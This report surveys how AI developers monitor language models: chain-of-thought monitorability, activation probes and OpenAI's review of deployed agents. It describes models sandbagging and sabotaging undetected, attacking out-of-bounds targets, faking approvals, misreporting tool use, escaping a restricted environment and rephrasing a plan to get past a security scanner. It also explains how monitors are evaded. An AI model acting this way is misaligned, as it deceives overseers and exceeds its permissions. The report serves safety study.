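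g-mean² tests whether a monitor actually detects a given fault, but it needs cases in which the right verdict is known. The DeepMind scores need only correctly answered questions, so a developer can run them routinely to find out whether a change in training has made the reasoning harder to read. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on the scores, since a model could learn to produce text that scores well without becoming any more open. They also say that the scores cannot replace tests with a model that is trying to deceive.

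### Control over written reasoning

A monitor has less cause to trust a model's written reasoning if the model can shape that reasoning at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability, which it called controllability, on 13 models. The test had more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case. The score was the share of attempts in which the reasoning followed the instruction.

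Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training both reduced it. In one small open-weight model, reinforcement learning cut the score to less than a tenth of its earlier value. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly.

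OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. It acknowledged, however, that obeying a style instruction is only a stand-in for hiding a harmful plan, and that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two properties in 12 models, using six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, and found that their relationship depended on the kind of control measured and the evaluation used. A low controllability score is therefore weak evidence that a model can be monitored reliably, though a sharp rise is still a good reason to investigate.

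### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong pressure on its models' written reasoning, but the company accidentally broke that policy. In reinforcement learning, another model often grades the work, and its grade helps set the reward. A new automated check of past training runs found that some graders had received the reasoning along with the answers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

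OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. It showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and added information after Redwood's criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The graders gave similar rewards whether or not they received the reasoning, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added.

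Both checks could still have missed a small effect. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized only those. That would be 15 trajectories in every million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The average reward would hardly change. But training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, and the monitorability score could stay the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals.

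In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues penalised one model for mentioning any of three topics in its reasoning, and its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. The same evaluations easily detected a second model that they had trained to make its reasoning uninformative in general. Broad damage would therefore probably show up in OpenAI's scores, but the loss of one rare and important kind of statement might not.

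OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one graded more samples than had been graded for any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties but noted that others may respond to training at different speeds. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training confidential.

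Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training.

A developer that prevented all such errors could still damage its models' reasoning in other ways. Rewarding good-looking answers can change how a model reasons, and a model trained on an earlier model's output may inherit the earlier model's habits. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

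### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports noise-corrected results from the December suite. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor received only the reasoning and when it received everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use. Astra scored higher only when the monitor received actions and outputs without the reasoning.

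Most of the fall in the reasoning-only score came from shorter reasoning that often omitted or weakened the evidence. At the medium setting, Astra wrote much less reasoning than Sol, more often wrote little or none, and scored lower on almost every evaluation. On three evaluations, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning of equal length from the two models.

It remained on two others, and in one of them the reasoning was clearly unfaithful. When a medical case included the patient's own diagnosis, Astra's answers shifted towards it, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for the same conclusion. A reader would find that argument coherent but would not learn from it what had changed the answer.

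Astra's better score on actions partly reflects a real improvement. On two evaluations, including the medical one, its final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. On another, Astra and Sol both leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored higher only because it concealed the leak less well. OpenAI does not count that higher score as a sign of better intentions.

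Sol was both the monitor and the comparison model. It may be better at interpreting reasoning in its own style, which would exaggerate Astra's decline. This bias cannot explain the empty reasoning, however, because no monitor could read it.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and the internal monitors sometimes missed its sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. That limit is less reassuring now that the range of such tasks has grown a great deal. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that the tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning are about ten times as long as before, measured by how long they take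 a person.

Astra also has far more control over its reasoning than earlier models. The news site Forkast gives controllability scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, and the system card confirms a significant increase. OpenAI found in March that further training tended to reduce control, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not found the cause, but is "fairly confident" that the training involved no significant direct grading of the reasoning.

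Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell how much Astra's behaviour has improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If the monitor relied partly on the reasoning, some of that fall could come from missed cases. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases from Sol and 60 from Astra. Flags would fall by a quarter even though behaviour had not improved. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it respects security limits, so the improvement may well be real, but the number of flags does not show how large it is.

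Astra's reasoning still contains useful evidence. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often attacked out-of-bounds targets. AISI examined a subset of runs that were especially likely to provoke this and found that Astra had considered the limits of its task in its reasoning in every one. In some cases Astra asked the user for permission, recognised that the only reply was automated, and went ahead anyway. This resembles the shop agent's invented approval, but here the written reasoning helped to expose the behaviour.

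### What is known about Astra's architecture

Some commentators blame Astra's design for the decline. Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers once, while a model with recurrent depth repeats some of those layers so it can do more computation before it writes the next token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online commentary, The Information likened OpenAI's approach to a published 2025 design.

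Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping. This implies that Astra uses some looping, but the account is second-hand and does not establish how much. Forkast goes further and blames recurrent depth for less legible reasoning, but OpenAI's published results do not show this. The system card's description of how OpenAI trained Astra does not mention looping. Its overview of monitorability mentions architecture once, where OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that no architectural change accounts for the difference in controllability. This does not rule out an effect on monitorability.

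Any causal link is therefore conjecture. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but he notes that enlarging an ordinary model would have the same effect. This explanation would fit Astra's shorter reasoning and the size trend in OpenAI's December tests, but it would not show which design choice was responsible.

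A direct test would compare looped and ordinary models that are otherwise alike. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures monitorability in looped models with a score based on the detection part of OpenAI's formula for intervention evaluations. That score does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get the maximum.

OpenAI says that a few more declines like Astra's would soon leave it much less confident in its current monitors. It has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gives no figure for that limit. It is also trying to reverse the increase in controllability and investigating monitors that read a model's activations, which are available even when the written reasoning is empty.

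## Reading a model's internal activations as it writes

A model computes activations for every token, even when it writes little or no reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does. An activation probe turns these activations into a score while the model is still writing. Researchers have used probes to flag invented names in the middle of an answer, and a related measurement to track how far a model has moved from its usual character. The results are promising on the open-weight models they tested, but how well a probe works depends heavily on the examples used to build it.

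### How a probe works

Suppose the online shop hosts an open-weight model itself and wants an alert whenever its agent makes up a detail. It would build the probe in five steps:

- Collect replies and have staff mark the tokens that belong to invented details.
- Run the replies through the model and save the activations of one layer. Each token gets a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.
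- Fit a linear classifier, which gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for invented tokens and low for the others.
- Score each new token as the model produces it.
- Choose the score that triggers an alert, using examples that played no part in the fitting.

The score of token i is

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where hᵢ is the token's list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

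Suppose a toy model has only three activations per token, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A token with activations 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a sum of 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.3 and a score of 0.79. A token with activations 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 has a sum of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first token triggers an alert.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In Llama-3.3-70B, it takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 70 billion. A judge model has to process the whole conversation again, which can double the total computation if it is as capable as the model it monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor.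 They work at Google DeepMind and tested the probes on Google's own model.

### Invented names in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, applies this method to invented people, dates, court cases and citations. They chose these because each has a clear start and end in the text. A monitor can therefore score one as soon as it appears, while a full claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

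To label the answers, Obeso and colleagues prompted their models for long responses full of specific facts, then had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities and search the web for each one. They labeled an entity as invented unless Claude found support for it. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as wrong.

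Often only part of an entity is wrong, as when the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the last two digits. The training therefore requires only one token of an invented entity to score high, and the entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

They also built a stronger version, a LoRA probe, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers. This improves detection but can change what the model writes. A penalty on such changes kept the smaller Llama's output close to the original, with very little loss of accuracy.

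The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell has the AUROC, then the share of invented entities or wrong answers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. For the long answers, the researchers adapted semantic entropy to score individual entities.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71; 39% | 0.87; 65% | 0.90; 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60; 26% | 0.87; 65% | 0.91; 71% |
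| Trivia questions | 0.81; 55% | 0.95; 86% | 0.98; 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79; 40% | 0.86; 69% | 0.88; 65% |

The results on the medical and mathematics questions are encouraging because the researchers had not trained the probes on the collections those questions came from. On long factual answers, LoRA probes for three other models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The probes did not always beat semantic entropy, which slightly outscored the linear probe in mathematics on Llama-3.1-8B.

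This probe predicts whether a detail is true, not whether the model is consistent. Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats every time, but the web search can label them as false, so a probe could in principle learn to flag them.

The false-alarm rate is still too high for most uses. If a reply names 20 entities, two of them invented, the linear probe will raise about 1.3 true alerts and 1.8 false ones on average. If errors are independent, a reply with 20 real entities will trigger at least one false alert 88% of the time.

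Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as the probe scored any token above the threshold. Without a probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping doubtful answers raised that share, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for real use.

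The labels also limit what the probe can find. Many false statements, such as "A manager has approved your refund", connect real things wrongly and contain no invented entity. If the shop's agent had made up a manager's name, a web search would be little help, because the shop's staff list is probably not online. The shop would have to label examples from its own records.

### Movement away from the usual character

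*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures a different kind of coherence, whether a model keeps the helpful assistant character its developer trained into it. Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, but the team studied other companies' open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

They had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and an oracle. Five sets of instructions and 240 questions produced 1,200 answers per character, and the researchers collected another 1,200 from the model in its usual character. A judge model removed answers that did not take on the role. They then averaged the activations over each character's remaining answers and calculated

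v = ā − r̄,

where ā is the average in the usual character and r̄ is the average over the characters that the model fully adopted. The vector v is the Assistant Axis. If v is scaled to length 1, a reply with average activations h has the position h · v, and a higher value means a more assistant-like reply.

There is good evidence that this direction is meaningful. Without using ā, the researchers looked for the direction along which the characters differed most, and found a similar one in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near one end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. Changing the activations along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers shifted Qwen's activations away from the assistant end and prompted it to act as an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. When they shifted the models' activations towards the assistant end,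 the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a fictional character to get round their safety training.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models they tested stayed close to their usual assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever of three models played the user. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience tended to cause drift, while practical questions and requests for edits kept the model close to its usual character.

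The latest user message had the most influence on a reply's position, so the change was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. That message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. A monitor that reads only the user's messages could therefore predict much of what the activations show, and a customer of a closed model could run one.

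A low position is a warning sign, not proof of a fault. In one test, run on each model, the researchers assigned the model a character in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful second replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained only 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. When the first reply was near the assistant end, the second was rarely harmful.

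Lu and colleagues also limited the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the limit τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ close to the model's average position in its usual character and applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

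Capping reduced harmful answers to the character-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

Capping also helped in individual conversations. When a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, the uncapped model endorsed the idea. The capped model treated similar statements as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

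Lu and colleagues propose that the position could serve as "a real-time measure of model coherence in deployment". Average paths and selected conversations support this, but a deployer would also need detection and false-alarm rates on real traffic. The conversations used simulated users, and the models answered without reasoning first.

The measure also covers only one of the shop's five faults. An agent can contradict itself about a kettle without leaving its assistant character. It is unclear whether the measure would register a curt agent selling warranties as a departure, since a salesperson may not be far from a consultant. A shop that gave its agent a pirate's personality would have to measure movement from that personality instead of from the assistant character.

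### Unfamiliar inputs

Neither experiment shows what happens when live traffic differs from the examples used to build the measure. Kramár and colleagues studied this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A coherence probe would face the same problem.

Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on prompts padded with computer code to nearly a million tokens. The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

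Averaging the probe's scores fails because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose the probe raises an alert when the average is above 0, and a request has 100 tokens, half scoring 4 and half scoring −1. The average is 1.5, so the probe raises an alert. If the user adds 9,900 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1, the average falls to about −0.98 and the alert disappears, although the original request is still there.

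Using the highest score avoids dilution, but a long prompt is more likely to produce a high score by chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeping the highest average.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
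| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Adding long prompts to the training worked too, but made it 22 times as expensive because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

The compromise did less well against other changes, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14% and 21% respectively. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash, the error rate was slightly lower than with either monitor alone, though the error margins were wide. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything.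 Google says the findings informed probes that it now uses on live Gemini traffic.

The shop should therefore include long sessions when it trains and tests a probe. If all the examples came from the first few messages, the shop would have no evidence that the probe still worked at message 40, where the agent's character changed.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors can make probes fail even when the model still interprets the request correctly. The disturbance is largest at the misspelt token and fades quickly over the text that follows. Numerical noise from the servers is less of a concern. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a probe that scores the user's prompt can be fitted at one numerical precision and batch size and still work at another.

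### Changes to the model

A probe's weights apply to one model's activations, so a deployer that switches models normally has to fit a new probe. Updating the same model can also make an existing probe less reliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes that were left unchanged when the model was updated. Measuring the false-alarm rate on trusted, harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, while checking whether faulty cases still scored higher than sound ones missed most of them.

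For example, suppose the sums are evenly spread between −3 and −1 for sound replies and between 1 and 3 for faulty ones, and the alert threshold is 0. If an update raises every sum by 2, the faulty replies still rank above all the sound ones and the AUROC is still 1, but half of the sound replies now trigger an alert. If the update instead lowered every sum by 2, half of the faulty replies would not trigger an alert.

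The shop could keep 500 sound conversations and run them through the model after each update. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about five alerts. Thirty alerts would mean the threshold needs to change, and none would be a reason to retest the probe on known faults.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested only two open-weight models, so it is hard to say how often updates break probes in general. Some researchers are trying to make probes portable by representing each activation as its similarity to a set of reference examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that this also helped a probe transfer between two sets of mathematics questions on the same model, raising AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. It made almost no difference on safety classification, and transfer was not always reliable.

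### Internal activity and stated reasoning

A probe can make few errors even if the activations it reads only tend to accompany a fault and don't cause it. If most invented details in the training set came from legal answers, for example, the probe might partly be detecting legal language. Researchers can get stronger evidence of causation by changing the activations and observing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

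*Legible Failures* (2026) studies cases in which a model mixes up items in a text it has been given. It compares the answer that a probe decodes from the model's activations with the answer the model writes. Where the two differ, it adjusts the activations towards the decoded answer, which raised accuracy on all eight models tested. A mismatch between the two answers can therefore be a useful sign of error, at least on this narrow task.

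In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a broader method that needs no labelled faults. For each layer, they measure how small changes in the activations affect what the model goes on to write, and average the results over a thousand texts into a matrix J. For a new activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

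where W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

These words can affect the answer even if they never appear in it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the list before the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

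Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to transcripts from safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct value without saying so, and "secret" appeared in the list. Another closely resembled the shop's false approval. The model had a second agent approve its action, then presented the approval as a person's, and "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the list as it wrote the message.

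The method also responded to changes of character. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's turn when it played someone else or continued a conversation that had drifted, but not when it was in its usual character.

A deployer could not rely on an alarm for "fake", because the same word appeared when Claude correctly identified fabricated search results and when it recognised that a test scenario was artificial. The lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misconduct might not show up. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and many of these are selected cases, although a researcher at Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

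### Monitoring without the weights

The shop can use these methods only on a model it hosts. For a closed model, it could instead feed the replies into an open-weight model with a probe attached. Obeso and colleagues tested this among five open-weight models. A probe fitted to one model usually detected invented entities in another model's text with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than in text from the model it was fitted to.

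Running a second model over every reply loses the shop much of the cost advantage. Probes on smaller models were less accurate, and all of them did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true statements. The drop in accuracy could be larger for text from a current closed model. The second model receives only the text, so it might detect an invented name but cannot show what the closed model computed and left out of the reply.

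## How OpenAI monitors its models in use

Unlike its customers, OpenAI can run probes on its closed models and read their raw reasoning. In 2026 it described two kinds of monitoring. One searches past ChatGPT conversations for faults, and the other monitors the agents that OpenAI trains and that its staff use. Almost all the figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can check very few of them.

### Faults that users react to

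*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI finds faults that nobody thought to test for. The method assumes that users react when a model disappoints them, even if they don't complain. A judge model searches for past conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assesses whether ChatGPT did anything that could explain the change. Models then group the faults by theme.

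Some of the faults it found are failures of coherence. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. After the user had waited for hours, it contradicted its progress reports and admitted that it could not do the work. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same question about whether to continue, a fault that a monitor reading each message alone would miss.

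Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This helps OpenAI decide which conversations to check, but most violations could still be in the others. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Checking only those 10,000 would cover 200 violations and leave out 900. It would also tend to leave out faults that please the user, since a customer may end the conversation happy after the online shop's agent wrongly promises a refund.

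Sheahan tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more of the real faults than the older o3 and o1 and rated their severity more accurately. Faults were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be false in everyday use. The whole method runs after the conversation, so it is review rather than real-time monitoring.

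### Predicting faults before a release

OpenAI also tries to predict how often a new model will misbehave once the public has it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the procedure:

- Take recent conversations with an existing model and remove its reply.
- Have the new model write a reply to the same conversation.
- Count how many of the new replies contain each kind of fault.
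- After the release, count the same faults in real traffic and compare the two rates.

Some faults are thousands of times as common as others, so OpenAI compares the rates by their ratio:

error = max(p̂/p, p/p̂),

where p̂ is the predicted rate and p is the rate in real traffic. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a prediction of 15 and a prediction of 6.7 both have an error of 1.5.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was 1.5, and the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. With errors of this size, the method can detect that a fault has become five times as common, but it cannot confirm that a new model is 20% better. OpenAI registered its predictions in advance only for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for 20 kinds of fault. It made its predictions for the other models after their release.

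The fairest comparison is with the two methods OpenAI would otherwise have used: assuming that the new model will have the old model's fault rates, and using results from tests with deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI relies on for its system cards. The simulation did substantially better than both on faults whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

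*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind the method. To find the source of the prediction errors, the researchers simulated a model that was already in use, so any gap between its simulated and real behaviour had to come from the simulation. They then measured the effect of changes in what users asked by comparing predictions from older conversations with predictions from conversations after the release. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. OpenAI considers this good news because it can improve the simulation more easily than it can predict what users will do.

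The method's best-known find is "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1. The model used its browsing tool as a calculator but presented the action as a web search. As with the shop agent's false approval, the model did one thing and reported another. Someone who read only the conversation would probably miss this, but anyone who checked the tool log would see it at once. No other misaligned behaviour in the study had a higher rate. OpenAI says an automated search of the simulated replies would have found the problem before release. That is encouraging, but the test was retrospective and this was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in this traffic, so we can't tell how many others the method would catch.

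### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as a test. It gave the same label to almost all the conventional tests, which were mostly artificial examples.

Some models often reason about how someone is overseeing them, a habit OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. A deployer can therefore rely on such a test more for choosing between two models than for predicting how often the chosen one will ignore a warning.

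Agents are harder to simulate than conversations, because a new agent may call a tool in a way the old one never did. The shop had this problem when it tried to repeat refund tasks from its logs. OpenAI handles it by having another model write the tools' replies. That model receives the original session, the program code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to outside sources. OpenAI then asked a further model to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons at first and in 49.5% with the extra materials, where guessing would give 50%.

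OpenAI took 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used agents built on GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 continue them. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. As a check, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions, and the rates of misconduct roughly matched the real ones. The match may be worse for more capable models, which may notice small inconsistencies in the simulated replies and realise that the task isn't real.

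Simulation also cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A million simulated replies would contain about five faults that occur at that rate, and chance could easily make it three or seven. A fault that occurs once in ten million replies would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Some faults that do appear may go uncounted, because detecting them depends on reasoning that the model may not write down.

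The shop could use the same approach before it switches to a new model. It could replay 10,000 past conversations with all actions blocked and have staff check the replies where the two models decide differently. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 500 would appear about 20 times. The comparison would miss errors that both models make, so staff would also need to read some replies where the models agree.

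### What privacy rules withhold

OpenAI studied only conversations from ChatGPT users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details before analysis, and published only overall rates. Sheahan's method has the same restriction on users, and her published examples paraphrase the judges' conclusions without quoting the conversations.

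These rules protect users but leave gaps in the evidence. People who refuse permission may use ChatGPT differently from those who give it. If 30% of users refused and met a fault twice as often as the rest, a rate of 10 in 100,000 measured among the rest would understate the true rate of 13 in 100,000. Privacy rules also prevent outsiders from reading the conversations behind a published rate, so outsiders cannot check whether the grader was right. In 2025, similar limits on reading conversations slowed Anthropic's engineers as they searched for the cause of users' complaints.

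Public data can partly substitute for private data. OpenAI repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a separate account of this work, OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. If a prediction is 10 in 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. An outside researcher could use such predictions to tell common faults from very rare ones, but checking them would require the production rate, which only OpenAI has.

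### Reviewing agents after they finish

By March 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring the coding agents that its employees use. These agents can have access to internal code and computer systems, so a fault can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read everything the agent had seen and done, including its raw reasoning and tool calls. It too reviewed sessions after they ended, producing a result within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI hoped faster reviews would eventually let it check actions before they happen.

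In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or at most about one in 10,000, and OpenAI's staff had staged many of these to test the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

There may have been few alerts because serious misconduct was very rare or because the monitor missed it. The staged cases could help show which, because staff knew how many they had planted. For example, if the monitor had caught 450 of 500 staged cases, its detection rate on that kind of misconduct would be 90%. But the published totals do not include the number of staged cases it missed.

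OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, plus others they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees reported 30 cases and the monitor caught them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. With 300 reports, the limit would be about 1%. Both figures would apply only to misconduct that employees are likely to notice and report. If an agent concealed a mistake well, employees would not report it and the monitor might miss it too.

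A monitor from the same model family as the agent could share its blind spots or, in theory, deliberately hide its misbehavior. OpenAI reduced this risk, but did not eliminate it, by having several monitors, including older models, review each trajectory.

### Why single actions were not enough

Later in the spring, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access while it changed the model and the monitoring.

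In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions instead of the user's, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it carried out the same plan in a form the scanner did not recognise. A control that checked each action separately could approve every step. The purpose was obvious from the whole sequence, and the model had stated it in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Such a control could also miss the shop agent's false approval.

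OpenAI's new monitor therefore follows the entire trajectory as it develops. Unlike the system from March, it works in real time. It can pause the session and alert the employee, who can inspect the agent's actions and resume the session if the alarm is false. However, the employee wants the task finished and may dismiss an alert too quickly if the agent seems to be making progress.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer. If the shop's agent pushes warranties at message 40 because it has forgotten the rule against it, this training might help more than another monitor.

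To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged every missed case low in severity. OpenAI did not publish the counts. The model did not necessarily repeat its misconduct in each replay, which makes the comparison less exact.

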